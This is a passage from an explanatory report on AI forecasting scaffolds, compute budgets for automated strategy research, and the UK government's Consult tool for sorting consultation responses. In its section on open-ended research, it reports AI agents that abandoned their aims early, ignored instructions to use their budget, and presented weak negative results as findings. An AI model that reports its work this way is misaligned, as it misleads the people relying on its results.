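2. The software averages the ten probabilities.
3. A supervisor, which is another copy of the model, reads the reasoning behind all ten forecasts, looks for disagreements and searches for facts that would settle them. Its own forecast replaces the average only if it reports high confidence.
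4. A formula moves the result away from 50%, to correct for the model's caution.

Halawi and colleagues' 2024 forecaster already had this basic design, according to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026). It combined searching, structured reasoning and several forecasts, and came close to the accuracy of competitive human crowds.

### Searching for evidence

Alur and colleagues tested the parts of their system on 498 ForecastBench questions. The average of several forecasts had a Brier score of 0.123 without search and 0.114 with it (lower is better). With the weaker of two search services, a model that had to write its three queries in advance scored 0.122, hardly better than without search. Choosing each query after reading the previous results improved the score to 0.118. Some earlier studies had found that search didn't help AI forecasters, perhaps partly because their search methods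 were rigid.

The difference was much larger on live questions. On 64 prediction-market questions that closed within days of the forecasts, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always answering 50%. The sample is small, but the answers couldn't have leaked because the events hadn't happened yet.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports a similar pattern in its bot tournaments, where prize winners used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for other entrants. This is only a correlation, and better teams may do more of everything.

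### Averaging several forecasts

The same model can give very different answers to the same question, depending on what its searches find. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) contains the step-by-step record of a similar system. After each search, the model updates a running note with its probability, the evidence for and against, and open questions.

One question was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In one of five runs, the model started at 50% and dropped to 5%, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% when it found the executive order and evidence that Google Maps had changed its label. Seven more search steps didn't change the forecast. In its final reasoning, the model concluded that the site used static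 map images, which might take years to update, and it submitted 28%. The site didn't make the change in time. The other four runs didn't account for the static maps, and the average of all five was 57%.

Averaging helps because of a property of squared errors. For any set of forecasts of one event:

average Brier score of the forecasts = Brier score of their average + variance of the forecasts

Here the average forecast scored 0.57², or about 0.32. The forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.20, so a run picked at random would have scored about 0.36 on average. The best run scored 0.08, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Averaging only removes errors that differ between runs, so it can't correct a mistake that most of them share, such as overlooking the static maps.

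Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114. Most of the benefit came from the first five forecasts, and taking the median worked about as well.

Having a model combine the forecasts is riskier. When Alur and colleagues asked a model to read all ten and reason to a better forecast, the score worsened to 0.117 because the model gave outliers too much weight. The supervisor, which searches for missing facts, improved the score to 0.1125.

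### Correcting timid probabilities

Alur and colleagues found that models' forecasts are too cautious. If the evidence justifies 85%, a model may give 60%, and it may give only 95% for something certain because "unexpected things might happen". They suspect that training on human ratings causes this. Averaging can make it worse. If ten runs each found different evidence for the same answer and each forecast 70%, the average would be 70%, even though the combined evidence would justify more.

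The correction replaces a forecast p with:

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Alur and colleagues set the exponent a to √3, or about 1.73, a value they took from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to their own test questions. A forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power of 1.73 gives odds of 4.33, or a probability of 81%.

| Original forecast | After correction |
|---|---|
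| 3% | 0.2% |
| 9% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 95% | 99.4% |

The correction helps only if the model is too cautious. Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the expected Brier score if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts, and worsens it if they happen less often.

Human forecasts can also be too cautious, so a fair comparison has to correct both sides. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a model that seemed to beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). But only the model's forecasts had been corrected, and without the correction it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Alur and colleagues also applied the correction to superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records, and their system still scored better.

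The correction could do harm when applied to rare disasters. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to release a model, the forecaster gave a 9% chance of a serious attack after an immediate release and 3% after eight weeks of safeguards. The correction would change these to 1.8% and 0.2%. If the original figures were right, the managers would think the delay reduced the risk by about 1.6 percentage points instead of six. A test on ordinary questions would not show this problem, so anyone asking about rare dangers should also look at the uncorrected forecast.

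### What the parts add up to

The table shows the effect of each part on the 498 questions. The comparisons overlap, so the gains can't be added together.

| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the model search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Adding the supervisor to the average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Correcting the average | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

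The supervisor is the most doubtful part. Alur and colleagues also report a score of 0.1076 for the complete system, so the supervisor may add nothing once the correction is in place. On a harder set of 1,610 market questions, o3 scored 0.1242 without the supervisor and 0.1258 with it. Murphy tried a similar supervisor and found it worse than a simple average, but gives no figures.

On the ForecastBench questions, the complete system scored 0.1076, which improved on off-the-shelf o3's 0.1221. The best models improve by about 0.016 a year on ForecastBench, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, so the scaffold's gain was equivalent to about 11 months of progress. That is close to the nine months Metaculus estimated from its tournaments. On the harder market questions, the gain was only 0.0066, or about five months of progress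 at the same rate. It would be just over two months at the faster rate for simple bots on ForecastBench's market questions.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

Alur and colleagues' system scored slightly better than the superforecasters on ForecastBench (0.1076 against 0.1110, where lower is better), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also ran it on events that had already happened, and *AI forecasting in 2026* is skeptical of claims of superforecaster-level performance based on such tests. Since then, developers have entered many systems in live competitions.

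In July 2026, ForecastBench's organisers concluded that the performance of several AI systems on the benchmark could no longer be distinguished from that of superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with a search pipeline. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

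The human baseline is the weakness of this comparison. The organisers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolate from them, which they acknowledge becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its *Not So Fast* is right that current AI systems are being measured against superforecasters' past performance. The organisers planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

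Entrants can also see the market price when they answer ForecastBench's market questions. Dominus (*The Copier Line*, 2026) tested 527 forecasters and found that none had beaten the price by more than luck could explain, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The two may therefore be level on these questions partly because both stay close to the market price. Alur and colleagues found that showing the price to a model without search improved its score from 0.116 to 0.103, while copying the price would have scored 0.096.

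A forecaster can be useful without beating the market. On the harder market questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better), but a combination of the two with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. The system's forecasts evidently contained information that the market price lacked. Also, many of the questions that governments and companies care about have no market to copy.

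Metaculus runs the cleaner contest. It hides the forecasts of its ten paid professionals, the Pros, from the bots, and everyone forecasts events that haven't happened yet. It then compares the combined forecasts of the best bots with those of the Pros. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where zero means equal performance:

| Tournament | Bots against Pros |
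|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences are too small to be significant, but the teams may still differ, since the margin of error in spring ran from −4.9 to +2.4. In the summer, four Pros still beat every bot, but Pros held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

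An AI has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to humans and bots. It finished first on 5 September 2026, ahead of hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%. A Cup has about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. But the most likely interpretation of this win and the Pro tournament results together is that AIs are roughly on par with top human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within months.

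### Products this could support

An AI forecaster at this level is much easier to consult than a human one. Astral Codex Ten describes asking an AI system from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% probability. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question's wording. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong, and nobody can check until 2040.

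Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) outlines how to turn such systems into "ambient superforecasting". Much of the work is in making the user's question precise. Someone might ask how good British AI will be in two years, which is too vague for a forecast to be scored. The tool would propose several precise versions, forecast each one, and explain how the answers might differ from what the user wanted to know. It would also warn users about subjects on which its record is weak.

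Forethought's "scenario planning on tap" would simulate what might happen if someone took a particular action. The user describes a situation and a proposed step, and the software identifies the important actors. Models then play those actors, while a "game master" model determines how their choices interact. The software runs the simulation hundreds of times and reports how often each outcome occurred and what it depended on. For the company deciding on a release, it could simulate both options and show where the results diverge.

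The frequencies could easily be misleading. If the game master consistently underestimates how quickly governments react, every run will repeat that mistake, and hundreds of runs will only make the result look more precise. Forethought suggests testing the method on historical situations, but accepts that no available test can fully separate real insight from a coherent story. Until someone finds a better test, it is safer to use scenario planning to notice what could happen than to estimate how likely it is.

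People may also ignore a forecast they dislike. In the Astral Codex Ten post, the blogger asked the two systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, which his own movement was working towards. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided the question was probably outside what they were good at, but admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged him. He may be right about the question, since the systems' track records come mostly from elections, wars and similar events over a year or so.

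### How long a scaffold stays ahead

A scaffolded system that nobody updates seems to lose its lead in about half a year. Cassi's system forecast 400 ForecastBench questions in October and November 2025. In work dated April 2026, Murphy gave the same questions to GPT-5.4 in a basic search loop, without the running notes, and averaged five runs. GPT-5.4 scored 71.2 and Cassi's system 70.8 on the Brier Index, which converts Brier scores to a scale where 100 is perfect and a coin toss gets 50. The comparison somewhat overstates how well plain models do, because GPT-5.4 still had search and averaging, and because Murphy ran it after the events.

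ForecastBench provides a weaker example. Its best AI entrant in September 2024 scored 0.133, and o3, released seven months later, scored 0.122 on the same questions. The older entrant had little scaffolding, since it was given market prices but did no searching.

New models no longer wipe out the advantage of scaffolding, probably because builders move their scaffolds to those models. Metaculus's tournaments include its own simple bots, each of which combines a model, a news summary and one standard prompt. The best of these bots came fourth and sixth in the last two quarters of 2024, first and second in the first two quarters of 2025, and tenth in autumn 2025. In spring 2026, none of the 65 that Metaculus ranked reached the top ten of the full tournament.

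Parts of a scaffold that help one model may not help another, so moving a scaffold to a new model takes more than changing a setting. Murphy's running notes raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but appeared to lower it by 0.4 for GPT-5.4. Correcting timid forecasts gave small gains with Kimi K2.5 and no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Alur and colleagues' pipeline did worse with GPT-5 than with the older o3, scoring 0.141 against 0.124 (lower is better).

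Some hand-built methods make forecasts worse from the start. Murphy tried replacing the model's own updating with an explicit use of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. On 80 questions, the best variant scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 for the model's informal judgment. Components that supply the model with inputs, such as better news sources, are more likely to stay useful when the model changes than components that prescribe how it reasons.

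### What a short lead is worth

Half a year matters to a company that makes a few release decisions in that time, but an institution whose hardest choices come later needs lasting results from the work.

The most durable product is a record of live forecasts. If a ministry starts asking a forecaster its own questions today, in a year it will know how accurate the answers were on the subjects it cares about. It can't reliably reconstruct that record later from old questions. When Alur and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on old questions, it seemed to beat all the other models, but they then found that 17% of its news searches had revealed information from after the forecast date, affecting 57% of the questions. The searches, reasoning and outcomes saved from live forecasts could also help train later forecasters.

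A track record loses some of its value when the underlying model changes, because the old results came from a system no longer in use. The ministry could run the old and new versions side by side for a few months before switching. Even if the record is little help in judging the newest model, the ministry's staff will have learned which questions are worth asking.

An organisation that would otherwise ask a plain chatbot would probably get better short-range forecasts three to nine months sooner by adopting a good existing scaffold. Funding another general forecaster would bring them forward by much less, perhaps zero to two months, because a similar tool would probably appear within weeks anyway. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* reports that hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots, and several competitors publish their code. Funding a scenario-planning tool could save more time,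 because such tools are harder to validate and so harder to sell, but nobody has measured how much a scaffold improves them.

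## Compute allocation: reserving machine labour for strategic research

FutureSearch's forecaster spent $8 on a question about 2040, which almost any organisation can afford. Research into broad strategy could use far more money. Forethought wants someone to be ready to spend well over $100 million on running AI models as part of its plan for automated macrostrategy. The models would work on questions such as what rights digital beings should have and which emerging technologies will be dangerous. They might also produce new ideas as important as acausal trade, the theory that parties who can't communicate may still cooperate by reasoning about each other's choices.

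AI companies control much of the computing power that AI systems would need to do strategic research, and they have more profitable uses for it, so someone would have to decide in advance to set some aside.

### Preparing before the models are ready

Most of the work in the plan should be finished before heavy spending on compute starts. Forethought suggests collecting ratings and examples from people such as philosophy graduate students, then building benchmarks that distinguish good reasoning from sycophancy, agreeableness and avoidance of taboo conclusions. One test might give a model a sound argument for an unpopular conclusion and check whether it rates the argument as sound.

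Scaffolds would organise the research. A thousand copies of a model without access to each other's results would mostly repeat the same work, so Forethought also wants AI researchers to have a better way to build on earlier findings than journals and peer review. Human managers would practise with each new model so that they already know how to get good work out of it when the budget grows.

Meanwhile, the organisers would negotiate with compute providers and AI companies for the right to rent computing power later and priority access to new frontier models. They would also ask decision-makers for soft commitments to draw on the findings, and build a reputation that gives them a reason to listen. The goal is a detailed plan for increasing macrostrategy research output 100-fold. Forethought tells applicants in its job advertisement *Operations Associate / Manager* that its own budget for automated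 research may have to grow enormously.

### What $100 million buys

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a list price of $20 per million output tokens, so $100 million buys 5 trillion tokens. If a research report takes 2 million tokens of reasoning and drafting, it costs $40, and $100 million pays for 2.5 million reports.

That calculation leaves out input, which can cost much more than output because an agent rereads its material at every step. James Tillman, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord*, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt an existing program from scratch. The run had a budget of a billion tokens, but the model generated only about 2 million. If we assume the rest cost $0.50 per million, they would add about $500 to the $40.

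*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a budget of $3,000 in model fees to produce one paper.

| Assumed cost of a report | Basis | Reports for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 2 million output tokens, no input | 2,500,000 |
| $540 | The same, plus nearly a billion input tokens | 185,000 |
| $3,000 | Budget set by Kirgis and colleagues | 33,000 |

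Even 33,000 reports are too many for people to check. At two hours each, reading them would take one person almost 40 years of full-time work. An AI judge would have to choose which ones people see, and small error rates matter at this scale. Suppose 100 of the reports are excellent and the judge finds all of them, but also passes 1% of the rest. People would receive about 330 poor reports along with the 100 good ones. This is a strong reason to build the evaluations before buying the tokens.

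### Problems that a program can check

Mathematics avoids this difficulty because software can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that were still unresolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, within 72 hours and a $300 budget.

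A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. Including failed attempts, the cost was roughly $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem.

Further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, raised its total to five. One of the new results answered a question that Erdős first asked in 1931 about sets in which every selection of numbers has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. He conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. It succeeded in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384.

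The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Spending eleven times as much had produced two and a half times as many solutions. The successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so nearly all the money went to failed attempts. The 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems achieved nothing.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, notes that many studies find similar diminishing returns, which are roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in spending improves the score by about the same amount. METR also sees some reason to think new models matter most at high spending, because they reach scores that an older model could hardly have reached at any price. Buying a huge amount of work from today's model may therefore achieve less than buying a little from its successor.

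Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of its 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The list doesn't include the cost of those proofs, so readers can't tell from it how much of the progress came from a better model and how much from more compute.

The test may understate the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines when formalised. But Erdős had already done a large part of the work by choosing the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often harder than answering it. A macrostrategy researcher also has to find the questions, and has no program to check the answers.

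### Research that needs judgment

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent on this more open-ended kind of work. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model fees, further credits for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

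The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but rejected them after tests on small datasets, some of them synthetic, and presented the weak negative results as findings. On both papers, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

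More compute would probably not have fixed these papers, since the agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They could see how much remained, and their instructions encouraged them to use it. AI reviewers read the drafts over dozens of rounds, never recommended acceptance, and found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the results they already had.

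A human manager might have told the agents to drop a failing approach or use a bigger dataset, which supports Forethought's idea of training managers in advance. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether a manager would help, so it is unclear how much of the problem a manager could fix or how many agents one manager could supervise.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. Stronger models have since come out and may do better. However, an agent could find it even harder to notice that it has reached a dead end in macrostrategy than in AI research, because many macrostrategy questions can't be tested by experiment.

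### Why some tasks reward longer runs

Tillman's essay suggests why using more compute helps with some tasks and not others. During reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks of limited length, perhaps with no more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning. After training, some models gain nothing from reasoning for longer than that, while others keep improving far beyond the limit. Tillman calls this continued improvement "compute extrapolation".

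He describes an experiment in which researchers trained versions of a small model on competition mathematics, with at most about 24,000 tokens per problem. The version with ordinary training levelled off at about 30% once it passed that length. Another version learned to work in chunks, repeatedly discarding most of its earlier reasoning and continuing from the last part. It scored about 35% at 128,000 tokens, and its score was still rising.

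Recent commercial models also seem to use long runs better than their predecessors. Tillman cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord of how AI agents and people improve with more effort. To match a person's gain from ten times as much time, Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many tokens, and Opus 4.6 about 46 times as many. Both figures have wide margins of error.

Tillman expects compute extrapolation to come more easily in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise a small step forward. A new draft of a strategy for governing digital minds may read better without being any closer to the truth. If the model can't tell the difference, a longer run gives it more chances to go wrong as well as to improve. The evidence that longer reasoning helps models judge arguments is also mixed, so the returns from mathematics may not carry over to macrostrategy.

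### How far promises bind

Anyone who reserves compute for later use has to trust the supplier to deliver it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's share had never come close to 20%.

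The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's compute triples every year (an illustrative rate), 20% of the starting amount is less than 1% of the total three years later. OpenAI published no schedule for delivering the compute, and nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge.

More recent commitments have mostly promised money. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, announced $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the sum. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with about £15 million, funded research on keeping AI systems under control. It offered grants of up to £1 million and access to a pool of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. Neither commitment reserved anything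 for macrostrategy.

A firmer agreement would state an amount in dollars or chip-hours, a delivery date and a penalty for failing to deliver. Organisers can get these terms for ordinary cloud computing by signing a prepaid contract. Priority access to new models is harder to guarantee because a responsible company must be free to withhold a model it considers dangerous. The organisers could reduce the risk of being left without access by making agreements with several companies and building scaffolds that work with any of their models.

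### Who can set compute aside

An AI company could start sooner than anyone else, since it has the chips and can use a new model internally before releasing it. But every chip-hour it gives to macrostrategy is one it can't sell or use to train its next model. The company may also dislike the findings, especially if they suggest that it should slow down. An outside organisation would have reason to ask how the company chose the questions and whether it published any findings it disliked.

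A foundation would avoid some of these conflicts. It could buy tokens at list price from several companies and publish everything, though without a special agreement it would get access to each model only when it was released. For groups with less money, Forethought suggests publicly evaluating other people's epistemic tools. This could cost much less than building the tools and would put pressure on companies that can afford to build them.

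For macrostrategy, a government might achieve more by paying for access to a company's models than by buying chips. Researchers can apply for time on a public supercomputer such as Britain's Isambard-AI, which has more than 5,000 advanced chips. But it can't run a closed commercial model unless the developer agrees, and openly available models are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

A government could also change what companies do with their own compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as running existing models and developing new applications. This could free a large amount of compute, but the incentives would favour advertising tools as much as forecasting tools, since both count as new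 applications. To help epistemic tools, officials would have to reward those uses separately.

### The case for waiting

Machine research is likely to become cheaper. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that people should sometimes leave a task until AI can do it at low cost, and concentrate on other things for now. Suppose the price of a given quality of research falls tenfold each year. Work that costs $100 million today would then cost:

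100 × 10^(−t/12) million dollars after t months

The same work would cost about $56 million after three months, $32 million after six and $10 million after a year. Someone who spends the $100 million now pays an extra $44 million to have the results three months earlier, or $68 million to have them six months earlier. This could be worth it if the results are needed before an irreversible decision on how to govern advanced AI, but not for a question that can wait.

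Tillman argues that paying early can be rational when being first brings a large advantage, even if the next generation of models could do the task for a tenth or a thousandth of the cost. His examples are patents, prestige and research that speeds up further research. Being first rarely brings such an advantage in macrostrategy, since a good way to govern digital minds is equally good whoever thinks of it first. The case for paying early for macrostrategy research therefore depends on whether it can inform a decision that will come before the price falls.

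AI may do little to speed up the preparation, because negotiating with suppliers, earning the trust of officials and collecting expert ratings all take human time. Forethought also suggests designing ways for models to improve by practising against themselves. Models might be able to benefit from a good design before they are capable enough to devise it, so human designers could bring that improvement forward.

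People will also need time to absorb the answers. In another *ForeWord* essay, Stefan Torges distinguishes learning facts, which he thinks AI can greatly speed up, from changing one's values, which requires people to go through the experience and reflection themselves. If a government has a year to decide on rights for digital minds and a report arrives in the last week, its officials will have little choice but to defer to it or ignore it.

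A funder could start preparing now but hold back most of the money until a trial shows that spending more on compute improves the research. The trial could produce three reports on each of 30 strategic questions, using $30, $300 and $3,000 of compute, for about $100,000 in total. Experts would then rate the 90 reports without knowing what each cost, which would take about 180 hours at two hours per report. If the $3,000 reports were no better than the $30 ones, the funder would have little reason to spend $100 million with those models and scaffolds. If they were clearly better, the funder could scale up in stages.

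### How much time it could buy

For work that a program can check, using ten times the inference compute brings about the same gain as 5 to 10 months of ordinary progress, by the conversion used earlier. Macrostrategy would probably gain much less at present, given that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study didn't spend the money they had. A reasonable guess is that extra spending alone would bring zero to three months' worth of progress, though the gain could rise if newer models learn to recognise their own progress.

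Preparation could save more time. If the organisers wait until a capable model appears before raising money, negotiating access and training managers, they might need six months before the research starts. Doing this beforehand would save most of that time, unless AI companies were already running similar research. Allowing for that, a saving of two to five months seems plausible, slightly below Forethought's guess of three to six months for its whole plan. Most of the saving would come from work that costs a small fraction of $100 million.

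## Early adoption: AI decision support inside government

If AI researchers finish a strategy report six months early, this saves no time if officials still read it when they would have anyway. Similarly, an accurate forecaster doesn't help a ministry that hasn't approved it. Once a good tool exists, getting people to use it earlier may be the only way left to benefit from it sooner.

Writing for Forethought, Finnveden most wanted AI companies and governments to have good advice early because of the decisions they will make. He also wanted AI companies to start their own forecasting projects, since outside tools may fall behind the models those companies keep for internal use. He thought companies, governments and opposition parties might need strong tools at about the same time, so that each could check how the others used them.

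### How Consult sorts public responses

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, in which people comment on a proposed policy. Some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors normally read them, list the common themes and count how often each one appears. Consult, a tool built by a government team called the Incubator for AI, does much of this with a language model. DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, described in May 2025 how it worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

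1. The model adds background to each consultation question so that it makes sense on its own.
2. It labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It reads the answers in batches and lists the themes in each batch.
4. It merges similar themes into one list and words them neutrally.
5. It goes through the answers again and assigns each one to the themes it mentions, giving a reason.

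For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

Officials check the work at two points. Before the last step, policy staff can add, merge, split or reword themes. Afterwards, reviewers see each answer beside its themes and correct the themes by ticking boxes.

Consult is a modest form of decision support. A minister learns what people wrote and roughly how often, but gets no forecast of the policy's effects and no advice on whether to adopt it. Consult is still a useful case because the government has published detailed evaluations and the dates of the main steps.

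### How well Consult agrees with officials

The evaluations use an F1 score, which measures how far two sets of themes overlap:

F1 = 2 × themes in both sets / (themes in Consult's set + themes in the reviewer's set)

If Consult assigns themes A and B, and a reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1. The evaluators average the scores over all answers that have at least one theme.

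In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) reported the first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. A review of the water industry followed, which the UK government described in a press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The largest test came later, in Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), and covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits.

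| Consultation | Size | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | About 2,000 submissions | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
| Water industry | More than 50,000 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 70,738 answers for Consult, 17,000 for pairs of reviewers | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Disability benefits, campaign website, first phase | 3,000 answers | About 0.46 and 0.42 | About 0.48 |
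| The same, second phase | 1,500 answers | About 0.86 | Not tested |

In the main benefits test, Consult's choice of themes seems to match officials' choices more closely than those choices match each other. But the reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, so anyone in a hurry could leave them unchanged. The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between those phases.

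The campaign answers allow a fairer comparison because the first phase produced all three scores from the same answers. In that phase, Consult's sorting matched the reviewers' slightly less closely than the reviewers' matched each other's. Consult's score nearly doubled in the second phase. The Incubator for AI found this encouraging, but clearer themes, or reviewers accepting more of Consult's suggestions, may explain the increase as much as better sorting does.

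A similar tool scored higher when reviewers saw its answers first. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 against people who had sorted consultation responses independently, and 0.93 when people corrected the tool's work. The tests used different questions, so the whole gap can't be attributed to reviewers seeing the tool's answers. Still, it is safer to conclude that these tools are about as consistent as another official than that they are better.

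The press release's comparison for the water review is weaker. Consult's results matched those of at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. If Consult had matched each group 59% of the time, and the matches were independent, it would have matched at least one of them 83% of the time.

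Small differences in sorting often have little effect on how themes rank. In the benefits test, corrections moved the average theme by half a place, and only 4 of 140 themes moved more than two places. But in one question of the Scottish consultation, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. The reviewers counted 250 for A and 329 for B, which would have changed the answer for a minister who wanted to know the most common concern.

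Consult was worst at identifying arguments missing from the list of themes. In the Scottish test, it used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. The reviewers later found most of the missing themes in Consult's original, longer list. After putting a lot of effort into editing the themes, they concluded that they should have trusted the originals more.

### What it costs and who uses it

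For the water review, Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The experts' time was by far the larger cost, even though they probably checked only a sample. At the Scottish reviewers' median pace of 23 seconds per answer, they could have checked about 3,400 answers in that time.

Proving that a tool works can take much longer than using it. In the benefits evaluation, 125 reviewers made about 105,000 checks, including second checks of some answers. At the median of 19 seconds per check, that is roughly 550 hours of work. The actual total is probably higher, because long answers took over a minute.

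The savings are worthwhile but limited. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. The UK government estimates that sorting responses by hand takes 75,000 days of work a year across government and costs £20 million.

By mid-2026, Consult had supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. Assuming 600 consultations a year, that is about 4% of those held since Consult's first live test in February 2025. The government plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing.

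Limited capacity currently seems to be a bigger obstacle than officials' reluctance. The UK government's *Consult* (2026) says that demand exceeds capacity and that departments must join a waiting list. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the team can't take on new consultations for now. Neither explains what limits capacity. If the limit is the number of engineers available to help departments, a little more money could bring wider use forward.

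### From sorting responses to strategic advice

Officials who use software for clerical tasks, such as sorting letters, may still ignore its forecasts on serious questions, such as whether a war will start. American intelligence agencies have long had the same problem with human forecasters. Their research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 that first identified superforecasters, and analysts could use an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020.

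Finnveden noted that forecasting of this kind never became widespread. He guessed that it is useful, but not so useful that a good forecaster without professional experience can easily outperform the professionals, and that professionals are slow to change their habits. He expected AI forecasters to have an easier time, partly because people already measure AI performance with numbers and partly because AI will eventually have many other advantages over human experts. The second reason is more convincing, because superforecasters also had impressive numbers and their methods still weren't widely adopted.

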